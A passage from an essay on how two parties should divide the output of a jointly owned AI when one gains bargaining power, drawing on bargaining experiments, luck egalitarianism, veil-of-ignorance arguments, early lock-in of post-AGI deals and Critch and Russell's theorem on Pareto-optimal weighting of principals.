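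An older experiment suggests that permission to use a stronger position may matter more than having earned it. In Hoffman and Spitzer's 1985 study, as Anbarci and Feltovich summarize it, some people won the stronger position in a game of skill and others got it by chance. People used the position most when they had won it and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, but the wording of the instructions had the larger effect. This looks more like entitlement under rules than desert, and it suggests that A's partners will judge its demand partly by what the agreement led them to expect.

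### Bargaining over something both people produced

In these experiments the experimenter provided the money. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2010), in *Information, uncertainty, and subjective entitlements in bargaining*, instead had people produce it together. They paired 348 subjects in Maastricht, who played department heads sharing a salary budget. Both took a general-knowledge quiz, and in half of the treatments their combined score determined whether the budget was small, medium or large. In the other half, the computer had a 75% chance of picking the size at random. The pair then had ten minutes to agree on a split, and received nothing from the budget if they failed. The better performer had no better alternative to a deal than the other, so any larger share had to come from something else.

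Of the 174 pairs, 169 agreed, and 82 of these split the budget equally. When people weren't told who had done better, 65 of 89 agreements were equal, and the better performer received 51% on average. When the researchers told them who had done better, but not by how much, only 17 of 80 agreements were equal, and the average rose to 55%. For a project worth 200, a 55% share would give A 110 and B 90, which is a modest reward for contribution.

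People bargained differently when quiz scores had certainly set the budget than when chance probably had, but they agreed on similar shares. In the first case, opening offers favoured the better performer more, people made concessions later, and agreement took longer. Better performers ended up with 53%, against 52% when chance probably set the budget, a difference that was not statistically significant. The similar shares might give some support to an A who gained power by luck, although the better performers in both groups had at least done better on the quiz.

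Before bargaining, Karagözoğlu and Riedl asked everyone what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Among people who knew the result of the quiz, the better performers put the better performer's fair share at 61%, while the worse performers put it at 53%. The further apart two people's answers were, the longer they took to agree, and about half of the agreements in this group came in the last minute. A and B can expect the same trouble, because each will find it easier to remember its own contribution than the other's. A clearer record of who did what may make their dispute worse.

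Disagreement over credit is probably most dangerous when a project disappoints. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* compares people who produced a joint sum through an easy task with people who did a hard one. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task, and especially often when the sum was small. When the sum was large, everyone reached an agreement, and most split it equally. People who found the task easy may have expected to do well and blamed their partners for a poor result. A and B face less of this danger because their project has doubled in value.

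Sharing by contribution may be useful even if nobody deserves anything. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) study groups whose joint output depends on the member who contributes least. Bargaining over the output could encourage effort by punishing low contributors, or discourage it by making rewards uncertain. In their experiment, it improved coordination. If B left its capacity idle because it expected half of the output anyway, an agreement that rewards use might lead B to use it. But the reason for that reward would be to change what B does next, not to give A what it deserves for what it has already done.

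### Whether popular judgements support A

Le Pargneux and Cushman asked people directly about the morality of using a stronger position in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (2025), which reports five preregistered experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Sam has less to lose if they do nothing, and participants thought it more acceptable for Sam to ask Frank to go down than for Frank to ask Sam.

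Across seven such stories, participants rated a request by the stronger person at about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the same request by the weaker person at about 42. They rated a flat refusal to do the unpleasant job at about 53 when it came from the stronger person and about 32 when it came from the weaker one. Increasing the advantage by making the weaker person's position even weaker changed the ratings by only a point or two.

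A's case is closer to the last experiment, in which the stronger person had better alternatives rather than less at stake. The effect there was only 0.13 standard deviations for requests and 0.44 for refusals, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 in the original stories. Participants gave the stronger person more leeway than the weaker one, but they still tended to disapprove, rating the stronger person's refusal about 40 on average, below the neutral point of 50.

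These results count against Luban's guess about Rich and Poor, that everyone finds it outrageous when terms follow bargaining power. Rawls's theory is unaffected. Le Pargneux and Cushman themselves distinguish theories that describe how people judge from theories, like those in the Kantian tradition, that deliberately place the parties in equal positions. A can use evidence about judgements to learn which terms B's citizens are likely to resent, and so which agreement may last. But that evidence doesn't establish whether their resentment would be justified, since a majority may simply have grown used to the strong getting more. Such opinions can also be unreliable. In the quiz experiment, better and worse performers gave different answers about the same budgets, so at least one group must have been wrong if there was a right answer.

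Most of these experiments also don't show whether people respect contribution or alternatives more when each favours a different partner. Feltovich and Nicholas (2025), in *Contributions, threats, and bargaining*, registered a plan to test this with 600 participants, but the registration contains no results. In one group, people who do better at a task contribute more to the sum, and a coin decides who gets the higher walk-away payoff. In the other group, the better performers get the higher walk-away payoff, and the coin decides who contributes more. Half of the time, one person should have the larger contribution and the other the higher walk-away payoff.

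Even in this design, nobody has a walk-away payoff that their partner helped create. An experiment closer to A and B's case could have two people build a tool together, let each use it to improve their own walk-away payoff, and then ask them to divide a prize. If the person whose payoff rose more asked for a larger share, the other could make B's complaint, and the experimenter could measure how often it succeeded.

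## Whether the new power is a windfall

If A neither worked for its new power nor won it by a risk it chose to take, that power is a windfall. A then has only a weak claim to deserve its 90, and B can ask, more simply, why it should end up with less than A because of an accident.

Philosophers called luck egalitarians have built a theory of justice around B's question. They start from equal shares and hold that inequalities are unjust when they reflect luck rather than responsible choice. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes their ideal society as one where people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they can reasonably be held responsible.

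Most of them rely on a distinction that Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, drew in 1981. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", when the gambler should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. All other luck is brute luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the examples of someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition, which is bad brute luck, and someone who buys a winning lottery ticket, which is good option luck. (Dworkin added that a person who could have insured against bad brute luck and chose not to has turned its cost into option luck.)

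Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, applies the same distinction to whoever has less. He thinks egalitarians should try to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's own choices. So a luck egalitarian has to examine B's conduct as well as A's.

### Luck that neither country chose

The lucky fit looks like brute luck, and on that view A should get 100 rather than 135. But A could object that both countries gambled when they built the AI, since they must have known it might help one more than the other.

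Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, explains why the outcome of a known risk can still be brute luck. Two travellers caught in a storm can stop or go on, and they know that lightning is equally likely to strike them either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. They made an informed choice, but the strike is brute luck because stopping did not change the odds.

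For an outcome to be option luck, people must also know that they can affect its odds. Vallentyne imagines two people who each choose between two options that they reasonably believe are worth 60 each. One option is really worth 100 and the other nothing. The person who ends up with 100 could hardly claim to have earned the difference. Vallentyne therefore counts an outcome as brute luck to the extent that someone could not have deliberately influenced its chances. Since neither country foresaw which industries the AI would suit, the lucky fit counts as brute luck. It would be partly option luck if B had known that the training data came mostly from chemical plants and had signed anyway.

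A luck egalitarian may want to go further than B's neutralizing rule. Suppose the lucky fit also earns A 15 units outside the project, which A keeps whether it stays or leaves. If each country gets 100 from the project, A has 115 and B has 100. Equalizing their totals would require giving A 92.5 from the project and B 107.5. B's rule only removes A's luck from the baseline, so A still keeps whatever it gains from that luck elsewhere.

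Vallentyne would equalize people's opportunities at the start, but he does not think justice always requires them to share brute luck. On his view, if the AI was as likely to suit B's industries as A's when the countries signed, they had equal prospects, and they should share the later luck only if a rule of sharing would have improved those prospects. In his example, everyone can have either a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing, or a guaranteed 10, which is all that would be left after equalizing. Insisting on equality would make everyone's prospects much worse.

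Brian Barry's counterexample is a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery, which seems unjust even though everyone starts with the same chances. Vallentyne admits that common sense supports Barry. The disagreement matters less for A and B, because they can share the benefit of the lucky fit with little loss. If they were even slightly cautious when they signed, Vallentyne's view would probably also favour sharing it.

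### When A wins a gamble that B declined

The untested power grid is the best case for letting A keep its gains, because B turned down the same offer and could have had exactly A's prospects. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate Dworkin's view with two colleagues who play the same casino game. One leaves with more chips, but they are still equals in the relevant sense because they took the same gamble.

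Now suppose B lacked the data or the engineers to build the grid. Cohen distinguishes having an opportunity from having access to what it offers. Someone too weak to use an opportunity still has it, but lacks access. In this variant, B had the offer but no access to the gamble. A's success is still option luck, but B's failure to share in it is brute luck.

B's compensation can be set at the value of the chance it missed. Suppose the design had an even chance of working, and failure would have cut A's walk-away value to 0. The gamble would then have raised A's average walk-away value from 20 to 45, so the chance was worth 25 if we ignore dislike of risk. Adding 25 to B's side of the baseline gives (90, 45), and an equal split of the surplus gives A 122.5 and B 77.5.

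Compensating B for the chance it didn't have seems fairer than giving it half of the winnings. If the grid had failed, B would have kept its own 20, and few people would have asked it to share A's loss. A stricter egalitarian might still give each country 100, on the grounds that B's whole disadvantage is involuntary.

A must also have had a real alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who can choose between a 75% risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. The farmer can avoid either danger only by accepting one almost as bad, so a lost crop is mostly brute luck. If A's old grid was about to collapse, rebuilding it was hardly a gamble that A chose.

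Both countries also need to have understood the odds. Cohen thinks a choice can be more or less genuine, and that the more relevant information people had, the less they can complain about the result. If B declined because it thought the design had a one in ten chance of success, while A's engineers withheld tests that suggested one in two, B has a good complaint.

The condition most likely to fail concerns the stakes. B may have understood that it was giving up cheap electricity without knowing that it was also risking its share of the AI. Suppose that the project is worth 200 whatever happens to the grid, and that the partners use the power-tracking rule:

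| Who rebuilds the grid | If the design works | If the design fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
| A alone | A 135, B 65 | A 90, B 110 |
| Both countries | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |

Even if B declines the grid, A's gamble in another country can lower B's share to 65 or raise it to 110. B can protect its share only by taking the same risk with its own grid. If B knew this and still declined, its lower share is option luck. But if B thought the old terms were secure, it never agreed to that bet.

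One test, based on the last column, is whether A would have accepted 90 if the grid had failed. If the contract guaranteed each side half, A would have kept its 100, so it never put its share of the project at risk. It can't claim an extra 35 from B as the winnings of a fair gamble.

Vallentyne's account of rewards supports this test. He holds that the rewards of a gamble should follow the public rules in force when people chose it, and that people have no natural right to whatever it would bring them without redistribution. A may keep its cheaper electricity under almost any rules the two countries would have had, but it may use the grid to claim a larger share only if the rules allowed that beforehand.

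Those rules could also require partners to share the results of their gambles. In one of Vallentyne's examples, people can either take 7 units for certain or explore for water, with an 80% chance of finding 10 units and a 20% chance of getting nothing. They are so cautious that nobody explores. If successful explorers have to compensate the others, everyone can explore and end up with 8. So a luck egalitarian can let A keep its winnings without thinking that every fair agreement must let A keep them.

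### Work, talent and the diverter's excuse

Hard work is partly chosen and partly a matter of luck. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains Dworkin's standard that a just distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". A chose to spend years retraining its officials, which counts in its favour, but it did not choose the schools and administration it inherited.

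If the partners credit A with a fraction f of its extra 70 units, an equal split of the surplus gives A 100 + 35f, which ranges from 100 if they credit none of the extra units to 135 if they credit all of them.

Nobody can measure f exactly. In reply to Rawls's doubts about effort, Cohen argues that such uncertainty hardly justifies rewarding effort at 0% rather than somewhere between 0% and 100%. Even a rough estimate helps A and B. If f is between a quarter and three quarters, A should get between about 109 and 126.

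A deeper problem is that effort can depend on talent. Suppose B's first AI projects failed because it had few engineers, and its officials then lost interest. With A's engineers, they would have worked as hard as A's officials did. If only actual effort counts, B loses out because bad luck discouraged its officials. If the effort they would have made also counts, B gets credit for work it never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma for individuals and concludes that either answer creates further problems.

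Some philosophers would add that every choice has causes nobody chose. If that makes all choices a matter of luck, f is always zero, and luck egalitarianism becomes plain equality. Cohen accepts that his theory may depend on the problem of free will and says "that is just tough luck". But he also thinks choices can be more or less genuine, so the partners can ask how much B knew, what help it could have obtained, and what it would have taken to use the AI better.

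Diversion is different because A took the power wrongfully. A might still offer an excuse based on option luck. B let A host the data centre knowing that a host could cheat, so perhaps B took a calculated risk and lost.

The excuse fails because trusting someone does not give them permission to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who would both do well by cooperating, although either could gain by betraying the other. One cooperates, knowing the risk, and the other betrays him. The person who cooperated took a gamble of a sort and lost, but the resulting inequality still seems unjust. Cohen likewise distinguishes exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone, from brute luck, and thinks egalitarians should oppose both.

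B may therefore be owed more here than after a lucky fit. If the diverted work was worth 30 to B, B can claim that amount on top of its 100. But A would then get only 70, and it can get 90 by leaving. B can therefore recover at most 10 of that 30 through bargaining, and would need a court or some other pressure to recover the rest.

### Anderson's objection

Elizabeth Anderson thinks luck egalitarians have misunderstood the purpose of equality. In her 1999 essay (summarized in the Diversity Reading List's *What is the Point of Equality?*), she argues that people are entitled to what they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part in a democratic state as equal citizens. On this view, inequality matters mainly because it lets some people dominate others. Her theory is about citizens, so it doesn't apply directly to two countries, but the idea still fits fairly well.

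Anderson's approach can condemn power that A gained by choice. Suppose the grid gamble met every condition, and A then uses the threat of leaving to dictate B's farm prices and foreign policy. A luck egalitarian who accepts the gamble may have no objection to the power itself. On Anderson's approach, B has a complaint because no country should be at another's mercy, even if the other gained its power fairly.

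Equal shares would not remove that complaint, because B would still lose far more than A if the partnership ended. B might be safer with a long notice period and its own working copy of the AI. If the copy raised B's walk-away value from 20 to 80, B would lose only 20 of its 100 if A left.

Anderson also finds luck egalitarians too harsh towards people whose gambles fail. If A's grid had collapsed and left A with nothing to fall back on, then under a strict rule A would be held responsible and B could exploit A's weakness. Vallentyne answers that egalitarians can support helping unlucky gamblers, as long as the rules announce the help in advance.

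Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Democratic Egalitarianism versus Luck Egalitarianism*, argues that Anderson's criticism of luck egalitarianism is not very powerful and that luck egalitarians can adopt many of her views, such as by treating social standing as one of the goods to distribute fairly. They can also point to a gap in her theory. Suppose 65 units each would be enough for both countries to deal with each other as equals. Anderson's approach then gives no direct reason to share the remaining 70, and A could take all of it. B's complaint about luck still applies to those 70 units, while Anderson's complaint applies when A has power over B, so B has good reason to keep both.

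### Equality that helps nobody

Critics also ask whether luck egalitarians would make the lucky worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose the partners retrain the AI to forget its chemistry. This reduces A's walk-away value to 20 and the project's worth to 120, so each country gets 60. The shares are equal again, but B gets less than the 65 A was offering.

Vallentyne would call this unjust because it wastes what the partners could have shared. They could keep the AI as it is and have 100 each, which moves 35 units from A's proposed share to B's and loses nothing.

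The objection is more serious when enforcing equal shares uses up much of the total, or when A could get more than half the total alone. If enforcement uses up c units, each country gets (200 − c)/2. B gets more than 65 as long as c is below 70, but A has reason to leave once c exceeds 20. If A could get 130 alone, equal shares of 100 would not be available. B might destroy A's alternative and leave both with 20, but this would be an absurd way to pursue justice. A luck egalitarian may say that this outcome is fairer in one respect and still reject it, because equality is not the only thing that matters.

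### Can a country have a claim to equality?

Many egalitarians care only about how individuals fare. Lippert-Rasmussen (2007), in *My Choice, Our Choice*, warns that someone who wanted men and women to be equal as groups would see something good in making the worst-off men even poorer to benefit the richest women. Equal shares for A and B could likewise benefit B's hotel owners at the expense of A's poorest workers.

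The countries' claims are easier to defend as claims on behalf of their members, but then it is less clear whose choice counts. B's government chose to decline the power grid, but B's children did not make that choice, nor did the citizens who opposed it. An outcome that looks like option luck for a country can therefore be brute luck for most of its people.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that members cannot always escape responsibility in this way. He imagines Adam and Betty, who would each get 100 if they both cooperated in growing crops. If only one cooperated, that person would get 90 and the other 110. Both refuse and get 95, while their neighbour Charles has 100 whatever they do. Neither could have done better by acting differently alone, so each is worse off than Charles through no choice of their own. But they could easily have avoided this by cooperating, and Lippert-Rasmussen argues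 that this weakens or even removes their egalitarian complaint.

Suppose B left the AI idle because its farmers and its hotels each refused to share their records unless the other did. A can fairly point out that the two groups could have made the system useful together, though neither could have done so alone. However, Lippert-Rasmussen is inclined to make exceptions for people who tried to cooperate, who were ready to, or for whom cooperation was unreasonably difficult. On that view, a farmer who offered his records has a better claim than one who refused, and a child has a better claim than either.

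Luck is a weaker argument between companies because their shareholders usually chose to invest and could have spread their money across several firms. A company's bad luck is therefore often option luck for its owners. Its workers may have a stronger complaint, but giving the company a larger share won't necessarily help them. A company can still appeal to its contract or, if a partner diverted the AI's work, to that wrong.

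### Where luck egalitarians and Rawlsians disagree

Rawls helped inspire luck egalitarianism by comparing people's talents and social starting points to the results of a lottery. Samuel Scheffler and Samuel Freeman, among others, think readers have made too much of this comparison. In the shared AI case, luck egalitarians and these critics both reject A's claim to a larger share if its power came from a lucky fit, but they can disagree if A gained that power by choice.

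If the project is worth a fixed 200 and nobody has agreed in advance to count new power, the Rawlsian objection to threat advantage leads to 100 each in all the cases below. A luck egalitarian who uses A's baseline and an equal split of the surplus would distinguish between them:

| How A gained its power | A's share on a luck egalitarian view | A's share on a Rawlsian view |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky fit | 100 | 100 |
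| Hard work | Between 100 and 135 | 100 |
| Risk that B could also have taken | 135 if the gamble met the conditions | 100 |
| Risk that B had no means to take | 122.5 on the odds above | 100 |
| Diversion | 100, less any compensation | 100, less any compensation |

The luck egalitarian cares about what caused the gap between A and B, and thinks B has no grounds to object if it knowingly accepted the risk of falling behind. The Rawlsian thinks A's ability to leave is the wrong kind of reason to give it a larger share, even if A gained that ability through a brave decision.

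However, if A may claim 135 only when the stakes included the next bargain, a rule to that effect must have existed when A took the risk. A Rawlsian can also respect such a rule, since Rawls let people expect the rewards due to them under just rules. The remaining disagreement is about whether the rule was just, which depends on whether A and B could reasonably have accepted it before knowing which of them would become stronger.

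## What the principals would have agreed before knowing who would gain

Before signing, A and B could have asked which rule for later shares they would both accept. Suppose they know that the project will grow to 200 and that the AI will raise one country's walk-away value to 90 while the other's stays at 20. Each thinks it has an even chance of being the country that gains. Under the power-tracking rule, each then has an even chance of getting 135 or 65, which averages 100, the same as a fixed equal split would give.

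The countries' preferred rule depends on how much they dislike risk. Economists often describe a cautious party with logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling its benefit matters equally to it whether it starts from 10 or from 100. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the certain amount that a party finds exactly as good as the gamble. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of 135 or 65 has a certainty equivalent of √(135 × 65), or about 93.7, so both countries would choose a fixed 100 over power-tracking.

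B can use this argument without appealing to desert or equality. A now wants 135, but at the start it would have given up its chance of 135 to escape the risk of 65. The two countries would have been insuring each other, so B would not have been asking for a favour.

The argument works only if the principals are averse to risk, because a country that cared only about its average outcome would value both rules at 100. Two companies whose shareholders hold many other investments may be almost indifferent to risk, so the argument is weaker for them than for two countries whose hospitals run on the AI.

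### When one country is the favourite

Now suppose both countries think A is 70% likely to be the one that grows stronger, perhaps because it has more engineers. A's certainty equivalent rises to 108.4, so A would reject an equal split. B's falls to 80.9, so B would accept any split that gives A at most 119.1.

| Chance that A is strengthened | Least that A would accept | Most that B would let A have | Joint gain from a fixed split |
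|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.7 | 106.3 | 12.7 |
| 70% | 108.4 | 119.1 | 10.6 |
| 90% | 125.5 | 130.1 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 135 | 135 | 0 |

Both would accept an equal split only while A's chance lies between about 41% and 59%. Above that range, A's early advantage raises its share by improving its odds, even though A has not yet gained any new power. Anyone who objects to shares that depend on power will probably also object to shares that depend on expected power.

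Rawls's original position would remove this advantage. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes its "veil of ignorance" as hiding people's assets, abilities and social status. A country's engineers and industries would count as assets, so behind the veil neither country would know whether it was the favourite.

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about how to choose behind the veil. Harsanyi's parties assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility, while Rawls's parties focus on the worst position. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* argues that the equal-chance assumption is untenable for the question Rawls was asking. When the parties are cautious and have a fixed 200 to divide, both methods give 100 each. The methods can differ when a larger share for one country makes the project grow. Of the two incentive schemes compared earlier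 under the difference principle, Rawls's method again selects 150 and 120. Harsanyi's method with logarithmic utility selects 190 and 105, because an even chance of those two amounts is worth as much as a guaranteed 141, compared with 134 for 150 and 120.

Real negotiators usually know something about their odds, so A and B might have reached a different agreement from the one they would have made behind a veil of ignorance. If A was the favourite, it would get between 108.4 and 119.1 when both knew the odds, and 100 behind the veil.

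### Ten thousand units or one

The case for an early agreement becomes much stronger when the loser could end up with almost nothing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress. In this scenario, if they make no deal, one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage that lets it take 10,000 units of future resources and leaves the other with 1.

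Forethought assumes logarithmic utility for both powers. At even odds, the gamble is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, while a deal could guarantee each 5,000. Both would accept an even split if America's chance of winning were between about 8% and 92%. A power with a 90% chance of winning would still take half, because its gamble is worth only about 3,981. The range is much narrower for A and B because whichever of them loses still gets 65.

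The joint gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. It is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 at 99%. Forethought infers that both powers should sign early. Their current estimate of the odds already reflects what they expect to happen, so new information won't change it on average, but swings in either direction reduce the expected gain. A and B would also lose by waiting, though on a smaller scale. At even odds, a fixed split gains them 12.7 units together. If tomorrow's tests will make one of them a 70% favourite, waiting for the results reduces that gain to 10.6.

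The principal that expects its bargaining position to improve more than its rival's may still want to wait. Forethought replies that the rival can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the gain that waiting would destroy.

These results require the two sides to agree on the odds. If each power believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible. A and B would also fail to reach a deal if each thought its own chance was 70%, since each would want at least 108.4 out of 200. The results depend just as much on the assumption about caution, because a power that valued every unit equally would see almost no difference between the gamble and a certain 5,000.

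Partners may also differ in how cautious they are. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they are scarce. Bob is cautious and Annie is not, so he agrees to give her 30 if resources are plentiful in return for 8 if they are scarce. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Both benefit, but Bob gives up a lot for his safety. If B were cautious and A did not mind risk, A could likewise demand more in return for insuring B, and take up to 106.3 even at equal odds. Wealthy countries can usually bear more risk, so this is another way an early advantage can affect the bargain.

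### Keeping the agreement after somebody wins

An agreement on equal shares would be easier for A and B to keep than for the two great powers in Forethought's example. A gets 100 by staying and 90 by leaving. The winning power gets 5,000 by honouring the deal and 10,000 by breaking it, and no court could stop it.

Forethought discusses several remedies. The two powers could grow at the same pace, each monitoring the other and retaliating against small violations. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly monitored each other under their nuclear arms treaties. Each power could also hand some decisions to an AI system that would punish its own side for breaking the deal, or the two could build a joint AI-controlled military force to enforce it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work, but warns that a country might develop the decisive technology in secret.

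A shorter-term agreement would be easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. However, Forethought points out that if one party is stronger at the next negotiation, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the early deal will lose much of its value. The parties may even race for the best position before the deal expires.

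Equal shares would also become unstable for A and B if the stronger country could get 130 alone. Power-tracking would then divide the 200 into 155 and 45. Before knowing which of them would be stronger, each country would value that gamble at only 83.5. Both would prefer 100 each, but without enforcement the stronger country would leave. The most equal division that would keep it in the project is 130 and 70, which each would value beforehand at 95.4. Cautious partners who can't bind themselves therefore have reason to choose the outside-option principle, which gives that division. They could get closer to equality by agreeing on an exit fee. If the fee were more than 30 and the other country could collect it, the stronger country would do better to stay and take 100.

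### Agreeing before anyone understands the stakes

The main objection that Forethought considers is that people may make enormous commitments before they are wise enough to make them. To assess it, we have to separate two kinds of regret. One is regret at how a bet turned out, like that of someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire. A's regret at receiving 100 instead of 135 is of this kind, and it gives A no reason to reopen the agreement. A party has a better complaint if it regrets the agreement because its reasoning was already faulty when it signed, for instance because it didn't understand what it could do with the resources it was giving up.

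Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers, each representing a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. B's officials could make a similar mistake if they signed away half of the AI's future output with no idea what the AI might do for an economy.

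Several safeguards could reduce the danger. Parties might have to show that they understand the deal, or the law might limit how much of their future resources they can commit, for instance to 10%. Courts already release people from contracts in extreme cases, such as duress or serious mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests that the parties could also let a future AI model void a deal that was badly conceived when they made it. It admits that none of these safeguards is completely reliable and that they would block some good deals too.

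A party could also use a voiding clause to escape a losing bet. To prevent this, A and B would need an arbiter who considers only what each party knew or could have learned when they made the agreement. The arbiter would not void it because the AI turned out to suit chemistry, but probably would if evidence showed that A had known about the training data and kept it from B.

### When an efficient AI should change its priorities

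The partners might also ask whether to design the AI so that the weight it gives each of them shifts as events unfold. Critch and Russell prove a theorem about when a Pareto-optimal AI has to do this. In the theorem, the shifts depend on how accurately each principal predicted events, not on how strong each principal is.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, although one of them will get nothing.

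No fixed weights can produce that plan. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below one-third, the robot gives the cake to Bob. In between, it cuts the cake in half.

Under the theorem, an efficient AI must estimate each action's value to a principal using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5.

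If both principals hold the same beliefs, the AI multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes. This is Harsanyi's earlier theorem, which Critch and Russell recover as a special case. The theorem applies to the lucky fit because neither country foresaw that fit. An efficient AI therefore has no reason to favour A more than before just because A has gained power.

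The result would change if the countries had disagreed about the AI beforehand. Suppose A had thought it 60% likely that the AI would suit heavy industry, and B had thought it only 20% likely. When the AI turns out to suit heavy industry, weights that started equal become three to one in A's favour. With logarithmic utility and 200 to divide, A would get 150, which is more than it is asking for. But this would be A's winnings from a bet about the AI, and A would get the same 150 if it had gained no bargaining power. If the AI had not suited heavy industry, the weights would have become two to one in B's favour.

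Such bets can become extreme. If A thinks each of ten events is twice as likely as B does, and all ten happen, the ratio reaches 1,024 to 1 and the AI almost stops serving B. A principal may also be able to make its own predictions come true. If A hosts the data centre and has bet on chemistry, it has an extra reason to direct the AI's effort towards chemistry.

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed shares. Suppose again that each unit for B uses as much of the AI's capacity as two units for A. With equal weights and logarithmic utility, the AI would give A 100 units and B 50. A would receive more because each unit for A uses less capacity, which has nothing to do with A's ability to leave.

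In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea on a simulated grid. Two principals each wanted the AI agent to reach a different square. One believed the agent's moves always worked as intended, and the other believed they were random. The researchers simulated the world under each set of beliefs, and the agent came to favour the principal whose beliefs better explained its observations.

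This confirms that the mechanism works in a very small environment, but not that people would accept it. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fair agreement to a more efficient one that favours the other side. The reviewer also thought principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer saw it as an advantage that the rule can penalise principals who lie about their beliefs, since they lose weight when events contradict what they claimed. Critch had been less confident of this in his earlier version, warning that principals might misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them.

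The most serious gap for A and B is that the theorem doesn't cover principals who keep some active control over the AI. In the theorem, the principals choose a policy and the AI then carries it out. Critch and Russell leave the case of continued control to future work. A might be able to retrain the AI or withdraw its data centre from the project. The theorem therefore shows what A and B should write into an efficient agreement, but not why A should leave that agreement alone once A has become stronger.

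### Insurance and hard work

Equal shares protect both countries from bad luck, but they may also discourage work, as full insurance often does. Suppose the project is worth 160 units if both countries make little effort to use the AI, and 200 if A works hard at it. The extra work is as bad for A as losing 25 units. It is worth doing because it adds 40, but A would get only 20 of that under an equal split.

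| Arrangement | A, after the cost of its work | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither works hard | 80 | 80 |
| A works, equal split | 75 | 100 |
| A works, power-tracking | 110 | 65 |
| A works, equal split and a bonus of 10 | 85 | 90 |

Power-tracking gives A a stronger incentive to work than A needs. A's work leaves B worse off than if A had done nothing, and A would still do it if it used 50 units and added only 40 to the project. Any bonus between 5 and 20 gets A to work and leaves both countries better off than if neither worked. If they didn't know which of them would get the chance to do the work, a bonus of 10 would be worth as much to each as a guaranteed 87.5, compared with 84.6 for power-tracking.

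A bonus requires the partners to recognize good work. If they can't, they could leave each country with part of the risk, as insurers do with the insured. They might count only half of a country's new power, so that the stronger country gets 117.5 and the weaker one 82.5. At even odds, that prospect is worth 98.5 to each country, which is 1.5 less than a certain 100. If all the new power counted, the gap would be about 6.3. Cautious partners can therefore accept a moderate incentive with little loss. Giving A's use of the AI half of the credit for its rise led to the same split, though for a quite different reason.

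Dworkin developed the best-known argument from hypothetical insurance in 1981, in the essay that introduced option luck. He imagined people with equal means who know how common various disabilities and talents are, but not their own chances of having them. He proposed that taxes and benefits should mimic the insurance these people would buy. For talents, he expected them to buy moderate cover. A policy guaranteeing the highest incomes would be a very bad bargain, because almost everyone would claim on it and the premiums would be very high. Someone who turned out to be highly talented might have to take the best-paid job available, whether or not she liked it, to pay the premium.

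A and B could make a similar mistake by basing what A owes on what it could achieve with the AI. Citizens of A who wanted shorter working hours would then have to work to pay for B's insurance. A and B would do better to guarantee the weaker country a reasonable minimum. A guarantee of 80 would leave the stronger country with at most 120, and an even chance of getting 80 or 120 is worth 98 to each, only 2 less than an equal split.

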